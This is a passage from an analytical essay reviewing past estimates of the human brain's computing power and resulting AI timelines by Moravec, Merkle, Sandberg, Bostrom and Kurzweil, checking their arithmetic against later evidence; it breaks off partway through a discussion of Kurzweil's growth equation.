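One complaint about MIPS was that they vary with the test program and the design of the chip. Sandberg thought the measure probably worked for similar programs on similar machines, but doubted that it was useful for comparing systems as different as a computer and a brain. He accepted it because he had nothing better, and because such errors matter less in an order-of-magnitude estimate. Moravec replied that he used standard suites of tests, which usually agreed to within a factor of two. That answers the complaint for comparisons between computers, but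 not for comparisons between computers and brains.

Sandberg thought the choice of the retina was a more serious problem. The retina is highly optimised and has much the same structure throughout, so it may be a biased sample of nerve tissue. It also has to be flat to work, which puts its cells farther apart. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a dense three-dimensional network and might have much more computing power for its size.

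Sandberg then made his own rough estimate from the structure of the cortex. Its 30 billion neurons appear to form roughly 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons, with each column representing a single "unit of cognition". If each column connects to one per cent of the others, there are 10^14 links. With 100 impulses per second on each link, the cortex handles 10^16 events per second. He thought dedicated hardware might process each event with one instruction, in which case matching the cortex would take 10^16 ops, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

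The result is sensitive to its inputs. Thirty billion neurons in groups of 100 make 3 × 10^8 columns, which Sandberg rounded down to 10^8. The number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so the unrounded figure would have given nine times as many events, or nearly 10^17 per second. He gave no source for the one per cent figure.

### Neurons or volume

Sandberg also rejected Moravec's use of volume to scale up from the retina, arguing that the two tissues differ too much in structure. He preferred to compare neuron counts. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's estimate might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". This is a slip, because Moravec had multiplied by 100,000, so the smaller ratio lowers his total to between 10^12 and 10^13 ops. Sandberg's column count, however, does suggest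 that Moravec's figure was too low.

Moravec defended his use of volume by arguing that evolution should maximise computing per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells, because two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size. He suggested that a single neuron with 10,000 synapses might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He admitted that extrapolating from the retina could make his estimate too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, and vision is important to survival, so evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average brain tissue. But the rest of the brain does not need to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs.

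Evidence about the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, supports Moravec on this point. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that the cerebellum contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 per cent of its mass, and probably uses less than 10 per cent of its energy. Most of its neurons have comparatively few synapses, yet an estimate based on neuron counts would attribute about 80 per cent of the brain's computing to it.

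Moravec's example of the neuron with 10,000 synapses supports scaling by synapse count. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses as the retina, so Moravec's 10^9 ops for the retina would become 10^14 to 10^15 for the brain. The multiplier therefore ranges from 1,000 to a million, depending on how one measures the amount of tissue.

### Microtubules

Paul Hughes, another commentator, thought Moravec had ignored most of the machinery inside each neuron. He pointed to microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. He argued that their networks are so elaborate, and influence the chemicals that carry signals between neurons so strongly, that it makes little sense to treat a neuron as an on-off switch. This was a looser claim than the 1990s proposal by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff that quantum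 processes in microtubules give rise to consciousness. If microtubules turned out to play a vital part in the brain's computing, Moravec would have to raise his estimates at least a hundredfold. At 18 months per doubling, that would delay his date by ten years.

Moravec replied that he had started from the retina's output, not from neurons. Any computing done by microtubules in the retina has already contributed to that output, so his method includes it. This is an advantage of starting from function, but it requires a full account of what the function is. Moravec acknowledged that the retina might provide "results no one yet suspects". Carlsmith lists several results beyond the edges and movements that Moravec included in his estimate. For example, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be and can signal that an expected flash has failed to appear. These results suggest that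 Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina is too low, though they are not evidence that microtubules compute.

Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, saw no evidence that microtubules played any part in the brain's computing. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the electrical behaviour of a neuron, already described neurons in the laboratory very well. Microtubules also occur in the cells of all animals and plants, so he asked why minds should depend so much on brains. He challenged advocates of the microtubule theory to prove their case by experiment in the paramecium, a single-celled organism whose behaviour he attributed to ordinary biochemistry, before talking about people.

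In his reply, Duch makes a strong case against microtubules but grants Hughes's other point, that a neuron is more than an on-off switch. By the figures in Sandberg's later essay, the full Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million ops per neuron, or about 10^17 ops for 100 billion neurons, which is a thousand times Moravec's estimate. Hughes could have used textbook neuroscience, without microtubules, to support more than his hundredfold increase. But a computer may not need all that detail. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs about a hundredth of the computation and may reproduce the behaviour that matters.

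Merkle's ceiling applies to nerve impulses, so it does not rule out computing in microtubules. A process inside the cell that used less energy could run far more often. A more general limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Carlsmith calculates that a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. He also cites a 2006 estimate of 10^21 ops for computing in microtubules. If each of those operations erased a bit, the microtubules could use at most seven times the minimum energy per operation, even if they consumed all of the brain's power.

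### Counting events and matching function

Merkle's energy calculation and Sandberg's column count are tallies of physical events in the brain. Moravec's figure is the computing power a computer would need to produce the same useful result. Carlsmith calls the first approach the mechanistic method and the second the functional method. In his reply to Sandberg, Moravec wrote that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". He dismissed the counting of events because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful computing, depending on how the parts are arranged.

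Carlsmith shows how large the difference can be by pretending not to understand a computer chip. The chip has 20 billion transistors, and its clock ticks a billion times per second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 200,000 times more than the chip's actual rate of about 10^14.

Merkle had made a similar argument about memory a year before his energy article. Estimates based on the number of synapses put the brain's memory at between 10^13 and 10^15 bits, or a few times more. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, preferred the estimate of the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and were later tested on what they remembered. They retained about two bits per second whatever the material, or somewhat more than 10^9 bits over a lifetime.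 That is at least 10,000 times less than the estimates based on synapses, although Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. Merkle remarked that the large number of synapses does not prove that all of them contribute to memory. The same caution applies to his use of synapses to estimate computing power.

The functional method, by contrast, works only where somebody knows what the tissue is for, which is why Merkle and Moravec both used the retina. For most of the brain, nobody could list the results a computer would have to match.

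The figure a forecaster needs depends partly on how people will build the machine. Thomas Donaldson, writing on a cryonics mailing list, asked Merkle what his number meant, since someone would still have to supply the software and design the computer. In his reply, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989), Merkle described a fallback in which engineers could image a brain in molecular detail, work out what each small region does, and connect artificial versions in the same pattern without understanding the whole. The count of events is more relevant the more closely such a machine follows the brain's own wiring. Merkle thought it more likely that researchers would combine what they learned from brains with what they learned from writing intelligent programs. In that case, the computing needed to produce the result matters more, and the count of events may be far too high.

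### What the agreement is worth

| Estimate | What it counts | Ops for the brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merkle, energy | Jumps along axons, treated as synapse operations | At most 2 × 10^15 |
| Merkle, synapses | Impulses arriving at synapses | 10^16 |
| Sandberg, columns | Impulses between columns of the cortex | 10^16 |
| Merkle, retina | Additions needed to do the retina's work, scaled by neurons | 10^12 to 10^14 |
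| Moravec, retina | Instructions needed to do the retina's work, scaled by volume | 10^14 |

Some of the estimates in the table are not independent. Merkle cited *Mind Children* for the retina method and thanked Moravec for answering his questions. Sandberg's column count closely resembles Merkle's synapse count. Sandberg used 10^14 links carrying 100 impulses per second, while Merkle used 10^15 synapses receiving ten impulses per second. Carlsmith found that most published estimates likewise multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, and warned that "if the basic approach is wrong, none of them are a good guide".

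The agreement between Merkle's energy calculation and his synapse count is more convincing, because one starts from the brain's power consumption and the other from its anatomy. Together with Meier's figures, it is decent evidence that the brain performs something like 10^15 synapse operations per second. But that rate doesn't establish how large a computer human-level AI would need. Comparing the event counts with the retina estimates would be a better test of that, and Merkle's own numbers for the two differ by a factor of between 20 and 10,000. Neither calculation can show whether the brain uses many events to achieve a modest result or the retina method misses most of the computation.

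Merkle's thousandfold range is tolerable for predicting when AI will arrive, but it matters much more for other predictions. In *Lillipution Uploads*, Hanson (1992) imagined human minds copied into computers inside bodies about seven millimetres tall, and estimated how fast they would think. He took Merkle's estimates to range from 10^12 to 10^16 ops, and also listed one by Schwartz that comes to 10^18. Under Hanson's standard assumptions about memory and processors, such a mind would run 64 times as fast as a person using the 10^16 estimate, and 640,000 times as fast using 10^12.

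## Nick Bostrom: a range of dates from two brain estimates

Bostrom asked when the world's fastest supercomputer would match the brain's computing power, whereas Moravec asked when $1,000 would buy that much. Bostrom used two estimates of the brain's power, one a thousand times the other. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and scientific creativity, and sets out a case for expecting one in the first third of the twenty-first century.

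1. A computer needs between 10^14 and 10^17 ops to match the brain.
2. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performs 1.5 × 10^12 ops, and this speed doubles every 12 to 18 months.
3. By about 2012, neuroscientists will know enough about how the brain learns for engineers to imitate it.
4. Superintelligence will follow soon after human-level AI.
5. People will want to build it.

### The upper and lower estimates

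Bostrom's upper estimate is a synapse count. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits of information per signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 ops. For the lower estimate he took Moravec's 10^14, scaled up from the retina.

Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the background noise, so many of the signals in his count repeat one another. He treated the thousandfold gap between the two estimates as a measure of this redundancy. He saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the cortex, and if anything expected the reverse, because the retina's task of detecting edges is simple and evolution has probably optimised it well.

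A program could exploit the redundancy by simulating neurons in groups of about 1,000. But Bostrom pointed out that if engineers can only work out these shortcuts by first building a whole brain neuron by neuron, the first human-level AI will need the upper figure.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that 100 signals per second is far too many. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 per second, partly because the brain's energy supply limits firing rates. At one signal per second, Bostrom's product falls to 2.5 × 10^15. His factor of five is doubtful too, because it converts bits into operations. In Carlsmith's simplest model, a computer handles each signal with a single addition, and the number of bits determines how precise that addition must be, not how many additions there are. Without the factor of five, the total is 5 × 10^14, only five times Moravec's figure.

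There are also reasons for a higher estimate. Bostrom mentioned that whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, and that tracking this timing to the millisecond would multiply his estimate by ten. He left this out because he suspected the other numbers in his calculation were too high, which was a good guess. The machine learning researcher Dettmers (2015) argues that the brain's connections process information instead of passively carrying it, which would add several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith reports his total as about 10^21 ops.

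The University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain* also reaches 10^17, by allowing ten instructions for each connection, but describes the processing requirement as something that "can only be guessed". Carlsmith finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough. Bostrom's range has therefore held up better than his calculation of its upper end.

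### The dates

Bostrom evidently started from ASCI Red, a supercomputer Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. *ASCI Red*, a page from TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, gives the machine's speed in November 1997 as 1.34 × 10^12 ops on a test program and 1.83 × 10^12 in theory. Bostrom's 1.5 × 10^12 lies between the two, and using either instead would move his dates by only a few months.

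Counting from the end of 1997, the waiting-time formula gives these results:

| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 ops | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 ops | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 ops | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's upper dates fit the unrounded product, so he seems to have rounded the estimate in the text but not in the calculation. His date of 2008 is a year later than the formula gives. He may have counted only whole doublings, since seven and eighteen doublings from December 1997 reproduce all four of his dates.

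The correction to the firing rate affects the forecast more than the rounding does. With one signal per second at each synapse, the upper estimate would have given dates of 2008 and 2014, and the whole forecast would have covered ten years instead of twenty.

These dates are for the world's best supercomputers, which AI researchers would not necessarily have. The US government ordered a computer twice as fast for nuclear weapons work, at a cost of $94 million. Bostrom thought it might take up to ten more years for comparable machines to reach AI laboratories, or less if funding agencies recognized what was at stake. Adding the full decade gives 2014 to 2018 for the lower estimate and 2025 to 2034 for the upper one. The latest date, 2034, is close to the end of his "first third" of the century.

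### Moore's law after 2012

Bostrom was sure that the growth would eventually end. Physics limits how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. Even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, its volume would grow only with the cube of time, and exponential growth always overtakes cubic growth.

He thought Moore's law would stop being useful for forecasting long before then, after about fifteen years. He expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its limits around 2007, though he listed several candidates to replace or extend it. Progress was also becoming expensive. A new chip took about 400 engineers, a modern factory could cost more than $2 billion, and the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development. He expected that spending to level off eventually, which could slow progress.

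For dates after 2012, Bostrom wanted forecasters to ask directly what is physically feasible. He admitted this gives a vaguer answer. A feasibility study can show that engineers could build a certain computer if people wanted it, but not when they will build it.

This creates a problem for his own forecast. The dates for the lower estimate fall within the fifteen years, but he got those for the upper estimate, 2015 to 2024, by extrapolating Moore's law into the period where he had said nobody could rely on it. His conclusion says that there is "no direct reason" to suppose the law will fail after fifteen years, which is true, but the later dates depend on the stronger claim that it will continue to hold.

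Bostrom wanted to restate the law as computing power per dollar because of the same worry about what would follow the silicon chip. By August 2000 he had an example of how this measure might outgrow the speed of individual chips. IBM had announced Blue Gene, which Peterson (1999), in *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*, described as a five-year, $100 million project to build a computer 500 times faster than any then available. Its speed would come mainly from using a huge number of processors at once. A graph of individual processor speeds would miss most of that gain, so Bostrom now said that the relevant quantity was how much computing power a sum like $100 million could buy. Holding the sum fixed also prevents a bigger budget from looking like technical progress.

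### Software that learns like a child

Bostrom favoured building a network of artificial neurons, connecting it to cameras, microphones and robot limbs, and letting it learn from the world and from human teachers. He did not expect programmers to write human-level AI by hand. His example of that approach was CYC, an encyclopedia-like database into which people had been entering facts and rules of thumb for over a decade. He could understand the sceptics if projects like CYC were the only way forward.

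This plan requires neuroscience to discover the rules by which the brain learns and the structure it has before it starts learning. Bostrom thought that there might be only two or three learning rules and that researchers were close to finding them. He offered "a wild guess" that discovering both the rules and the structure would take fifteen years, which gives the date of 2012. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier. By 2012 he expected people to know the basic principles well enough to use them in a computer, but not to understand the brain fully. His dates also leave out the time needed to train the machine, which would presumably be something like a childhood if the network ran at the brain's speed and learned as a child does.

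Bostrom worried more about the starting structure than about the learning rules. If each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, engineers would have to discover and copy every circuit. He gave three reasons to think that mental abilities don't each depend on a circuit of this kind.

The first was plasticity, the brain's capacity to reassign its tissue. Young children can often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, cells there became sensitive to visual features. People who lose their sight early in life can use their visual cortex when reading Braille. Bostrom concluded that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device, and that experience shapes most of its specialised parts.

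He also noted that the cortex has much the same layers and circuits everywhere, even in different species, and that human intelligence evolved too quickly for evolution to have added much detailed content. Whales are a problem for this view, because they have bigger cortices than people but no comparable abstract thought. Bostrom suggested that a small difference could explain this, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. That could be true, but it is a guess, and engineers would need to know what the difference is.

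Neuroscientists have since challenged the evidence from plasticity. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, dispute that intact brain tissue takes on new roles after an injury or the loss of a sense. According to a University of Cambridge summary, they found no compelling evidence that the visual cortex of people born blind gains an ability it did not already have. They also cite cats born deaf, whose auditory cortex seems to have switched to vision but starts processing sound as soon as the cats get a cochlear implant.

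The ferrets are better evidence for Bostrom. In a later experiment reproduced in *Against cortical reorganisation*, a ferret whose rewired auditory cortex was damaged could still detect sounds but was much worse at detecting light on the rewired side. The animal had therefore been using that tissue to see. The criticism also does not weaken his point about the uniformity of the cortex.

### The doubt about backpropagation

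Engineers in the 1990s usually trained artificial neural networks by backpropagation. The method compares a network's output with the correct answer, works backwards to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts the connections to reduce it. Bostrom thought backpropagation was fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training times rose too steeply for larger ones. It also needs a correct answer for every output neuron, and he did not see where those answers would come from outside a few well-defined tasks.

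In the first version of the paper, Bostrom (1997) contrasted this with Hebbian learning, in which the adjustment to each connection depends only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the network. But he admitted that nobody could explain how Hebbian learning alone would account for everything the brain can learn.

Bostrom was wrong about backpropagation. Developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections, including large language models. The computation needed to calculate the adjustments for one example grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of an existing text, so the text provides the correct answers. Dettmers blames the earlier trouble on slow computers, which made sound ideas from the 1990s unworkable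 until researchers began running them on graphics processors. Bostrom had blamed the algorithm for a weakness that more computing power largely fixed, even though he was forecasting a huge increase in computing power.

The neuroscience Bostrom was counting on was not available by 2012. Researchers have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Bostrom was right that networks could learn most of what they needed from data, but wrong about which learning rule they would use and how much neuroscience would be needed to build them.

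### Past failures and the step beyond human level

In 1998, Bostrom answered the objection that AI researchers had made such promises before by arguing that their hardware in the 1970s and 1980s had been far too weak for them to succeed. According to Moravec, whom he quoted, AI researchers in the mid-1960s had $10 million computers paid for by the military, but by the 1990s many were using personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. Budgets had shrunk about as fast as computing became cheaper, so for decades a typical AI program ran at only about 1 MIPS. Bostrom compared this to the computing power of an insect, and said that the programs had achieved roughly an insect's intelligence.

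If Moravec's figures are right, the lack of progress in those decades is weak evidence about what faster machines could do. This removes an argument against AI but doesn't show that AI will succeed. McCarthy thought the machines of the 1970s were fast enough, so he would have rejected Moravec's explanation altogether.

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. AIs would help design better AIs. Even if nobody improved the software, moving it to hardware twice as fast would make it think twice as fast, and a few such upgrades would produce what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with human abilities and much greater speed. Developers could also copy a skill from one AI to another without repeating the training. He thought that commercial and military demand would drive development up to human level, and probably past it even if nobody could guarantee that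 the result would be safe.

### The postscripts and Blue Brain

In October 1998 Bostrom reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a 10^13 ops computer from IBM for the year 2000, at a price of $85 million. This was on schedule or slightly ahead. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* records that IBM's ASCI White replaced ASCI Red at the top of the list in November 2000.

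Blue Gene fell short of its announced speed. Bostrom had expected more than 10^15 ops by around 2005, but IBM lists the finished Blue Gene/L at 2.8 × 10^14 ops. It still passed the lower brain estimate. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*, the machine reached 1.37 × 10^14 ops in June 2005, so Bostrom's range of 2004 to 2008 was correct. Speed had doubled about every 14 months from his starting point. In his postscript of October 2005, he noted that supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

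The same postscript describes a possible test of the upper estimate. Henry Markram's laboratory in Lausanne, Switzerland, had just started the Blue Brain Project with IBM. The project was meant to simulate a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, each with a realistic branching shape and the channels that carry electric current through its membrane. Its computer had a peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^13 ops. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole human brain in this much detail would require 2 × 10^19 ops, 200 times his upper estimate. If the project succeeded, he wrote, it would provide "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power that human intelligence requires.

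Markram (2006) thought a human brain would need about a million times more computing power than he had, or about 2 × 10^19 ops. But a million columns of 10,000 neurons contain only a tenth of the brain's 10^11 neurons, so scaling up from a single column to the whole brain gives 2 × 10^20 ops. Markram's million is right only if his computer could handle 100,000 of these neurons, which he said was its maximum. He also thought that more efficient software might reduce the requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That would bring 2 × 10^19 down to between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 ops, which is close to Bostrom's upper estimate.

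Markram expected a cell-by-cell model of the entire brain to take about a decade. In 2011 he told a supercomputing conference that it might be possible by 2023 with around 10^18 ops, according to insideHPC's *Digital Brain by 2023?* (2011). The Blue Brain Project ended in 2024 without producing such a model. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes the project's final goal as a model of the mouse brain, along with parts of rat and human brains. Its *Press Resources* put the total at 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

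The test of Bostrom's upper estimate therefore never took place. Even a complete simulation would have been evidence only if it had behaved intelligently, and Blue Brain's models represent average mouse tissue rather than a particular mouse's brain.

By 2008 Bostrom's range had widened. In a report on copying brains into computers, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he and Sandberg estimated that a model of groups of neurons would require 10^15 ops, a network of simple individual neurons 10^18, and a network that includes the neurons' detailed electrical behaviour 10^22. Depending on how fast prices fell, a $1 million computer would reach 10^18 ops between 2019 and 2042 and 10^22 between 2033 and 2068.

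In his last postscript, in March of that year, Bostrom explained that he had deliberately written of outlining the "case" for superintelligence in the first third of the century, without meaning to deny that someone could make a case against it. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50 per cent. The original paper had given dates for the hardware and a guess for the neuroscience, but no probability that both forecasts would prove correct.

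## Ray Kurzweil: growth that outlasts the silicon chip

Bostrom would not rely on Moore's law much beyond 2012, because he did not know what would follow the silicon chip. Ray Kurzweil agreed that the chip would reach its limits, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he thought computing would keep getting cheaper, at an increasing rate. His inventions included speech-recognition software and a machine that read print aloud. He first made the argument at length in a popular book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) added a formula, a model of why the growth speeds up, and a list of dates.

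### Five paradigms and a sixth

Kurzweil called each way of building computers a "paradigm" and counted the silicon chip as the fifth. Mechanical calculators came first, then machines built from relays (switches worked by electromagnets), then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors. Computing had become cheaper under all five, and he concluded that the trend was older than the chip and did not depend on silicon.

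Each paradigm follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then very fast, and then leveling off as it nears its limits. In a panel discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil gave the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers made them smaller until they could not shrink them any further, and then the transistor, which works on a different principle, replaced them.

Kurzweil's chain of S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth only if each new technology arrives on time and has as much room for improvement as the last. Suppose that each technology improves a thousandfold over 20 years and then stops. If the next one is ready by then and can also improve a thousandfold, computing power doubles every two years. If the next one is ten years late, computing power stalls for ten years and the average doubling time becomes three years.

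Kurzweil thought the sixth paradigm was obvious: engineers would build circuits in three dimensions, like the brain, instead of on flat chips. Each connection in the brain performs only about 200 calculations per second, some ten million times slower than an electronic circuit, but a vast number of them work at once. He favoured carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms that laboratories had already made into working devices. He calculated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

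At the symposium he counted at least twenty technologies that could replace the chip, and said nobody could be sure which one would. He was less careful in his book, where he predicted that three-dimensional nanotube lattices would be a common form of computer circuitry by 2019, which did not happen. One of the obstacles, mentioned in the book's own glossary, is that three-dimensional circuits have trouble getting rid of heat.

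### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explained the succession of paradigms by what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that each stage of any evolutionary process supplies better tools for producing the next, so the process speeds up. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new ones. As computers become more useful, people also spend more on improving them, which speeds up progress further. He also applied the law to biological evolution, in which the first cells took billions of years to appear and the body plans of modern animals took tens of millions.

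In the book he stated the law in terms of order, which he defined as information that fits a purpose. As order increases, the time between important events shortens. But he had no way of measuring order, so the law doesn't imply any particular rate of progress.

Kurzweil's figures for progress in general are shaky. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. He seems to have applied the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) comes to 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. Neither figure means much without a definition of a year of progress. Computing is a better test of the law, because historians can look up the speed and price of past machines.

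### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, showing how many calculations per second each provided for $1,000 in constant dollars. He measured speed by the time a machine took to add two numbers. The chart starts with the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, which Kurzweil placed in 1900, when he thought it would have become feasible. It ends with a Pentium II personal computer of 1998. The machines in between are mechanical calculators, relay machines and three generations of electronic computers. Kurzweil took some of the data from Moravec, so his chart is not a fully independent check on Moravec's.

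Price-performance rose by a factor of 2 × 10^13 from the first machine to the last. That is 44 doublings in 98 years, or one every 2.2 years on average. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the speed by a fixed factor. In the book, Kurzweil wrote that "a straight line is close to what I got", with a slight upward bend. By 2001 he emphasized the bend more, describing the line itself as an exponential curve. He said the doubling time had fallen from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year "now".

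In the book's table, the last of these rates, a doubling every year, appears only among the last three machines, from 1993, 1996 and 1998. The Apple II of 1977 provided 27,000 calculations per second for $1,000 and the Pentium II of 1998 provided 133 million, an average doubling time of 20 months. Tuomi later criticized the data themselves.

Kurzweil also had a theoretical reason for the yearly rate. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, and the shorter distances between them let the circuits run twice as fast, then the chip can do four times as much work every two years, which is a doubling every year. This reasoning assumes that designers can turn every extra component into useful speed, as other writers had assumed when they extended Moore's law from components to computing power.

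### The brain figure and its dates

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power with a synapse count:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 cps

He called this "conservatively high", and it probably is. A note in the book cites an estimate that neurons fire at most 250 to 2,000 times per second and much less often on average. His 200 per second is therefore close to a peak rate, yet he applied it to every connection all the time. With Carlsmith's upper figure of one signal per second, the same calculation gives 10^14, which is Moravec's estimate. However, Kurzweil assumed fewer connections than Bostrom or Merkle did, which lowers his estimate.

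He gave several dates for when a cheap computer would match the brain:

| Published | Cost of the machine | Brain figure | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1999, in a chapter on life in 2019 | $4,000 | 2 × 10^16 cps | 2019 |
| 1999, in the notes | $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 cps | 2020 |
| 2001, in the main text | A personal computer | 2 × 10^16 cps | About 2020 |
| 2001, from the formula | $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 cps | About 2023 |
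| 2005 | $1,000 | 10^16 cps | About 2023 |
| 2008 | $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 cps | About 2020 |

The entry for 2008 comes from Kurzweil's Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). He used two methods to get these dates, which explains most of the disagreement between them. In the notes to the 1999 book, he started from a personal computer with 1.5 × 10^8 cps in 1998 and doubled its speed every year. That takes 27 doublings and leads to 2025. He brought the date forward to 2020 because he expected the computers of that time to specialise in the simple, repetitive calculations needed to simulate connections between neurons. At one doubling a year, those five years imply a 32-fold gain from specialisation.

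The 2023 date comes from the formula in the 2001 essay. The essay also keeps 2020, presumably carried over from the book.

### The formula

Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data, where S is the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the inner power is 3.4^0, or 1, so S is 10^(6 − 11), or 10^-5. For 2000, the inner power is 3.4, so S is 10^(20.4 − 11), or about 2.5 × 10^9. S reaches 2 × 10^16 when the whole exponent is 16.3, which requires an inner power of 4.55. That happens 123.8 years after 1900, in late 2023.

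| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 10^-5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| Late 2023 | 2 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 0.65 years |

The formula also reproduces the other dates Kurzweil listed. One cent buys the power of a human brain in 2037, $1,000 buys the power of ten billion brains in 2049, and one cent buys that much in 2059. For 1910 to 1950 and 1950 to 1966, it gives average doubling times of 2.8 and 2.0 years, close to the ones he quoted. But it doesn't give yearly doubling until about 2015, although he wrote in 2001 that this was already happening.

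The curve also lies above every machine in the book's table later than the Apple II. For 1998 it gives 8 × 10^8 cps, six times the figure listed for the Pentium II. Unless Kurzweil had revised the data by 2001, his projection started about three years ahead of the computers people could buy.

The acceleration matters less to the brain forecast than Kurzweil's emphasis on it suggests. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 cps in 2027, only four years later than he forecast. The acceleration matters much more to his later forecasts. At a constant rate, the date for matching all human brains moves from 2049 to 2067.

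### Cheaper calculations after 2000

In a note to the 2001 essay, Kurzweil explains that his figures from 2000 onwards assume "neural net connection calculations" rather than those of an ordinary processor. He expected them to cost at least 100 times less, mainly because they could run on special hardware that, like the brain, handles signals of continuously varying strength. He estimated that a factor of 100 would shift the forecast by about six years.

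The chart therefore counts one kind of calculation before 2000 and a less demanding kind afterwards. The formula has no jump in 2000, so it is hard to see where it accounts for the change. If its later values refer to the less demanding kind, an ordinary $1,000 computer would perform only 2 × 10^14 cps in late 2023 and would not reach 2 × 10^16 until 2029.

The assumption has some merit, since a machine built for one repetitive job can do it far more cheaply than a general-purpose processor, as the chess chips in Deep Blue did. But the gain from specialising comes only once. Kurzweil could fairly include it in a forecast for brain-like machines, though it is not evidence that computing in general was getting cheaper at the rate he claimed.

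### Why growth should speed up

Kurzweil also tried to derive the acceleration from a simple model. Let V be the speed of computing that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because faster computers help their designers to learn more. Combining the two gives

dW/dt = kW

where k is a constant. Knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate, so both knowledge and speed grow exponentially with a fixed doubling time. This is ordinary exponential growth.

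To get acceleration, Kurzweil added N, the amount of money spent on computing, which itself grows exponentially at some rate g. The growth of knowledge now depends on N times V:

dW/dt = k × e^(gt) × W

The 2001 essay gives the wrong solution to this equation. With its constants simplified, the printed result is

V = A × (B^(ct))^(dt)

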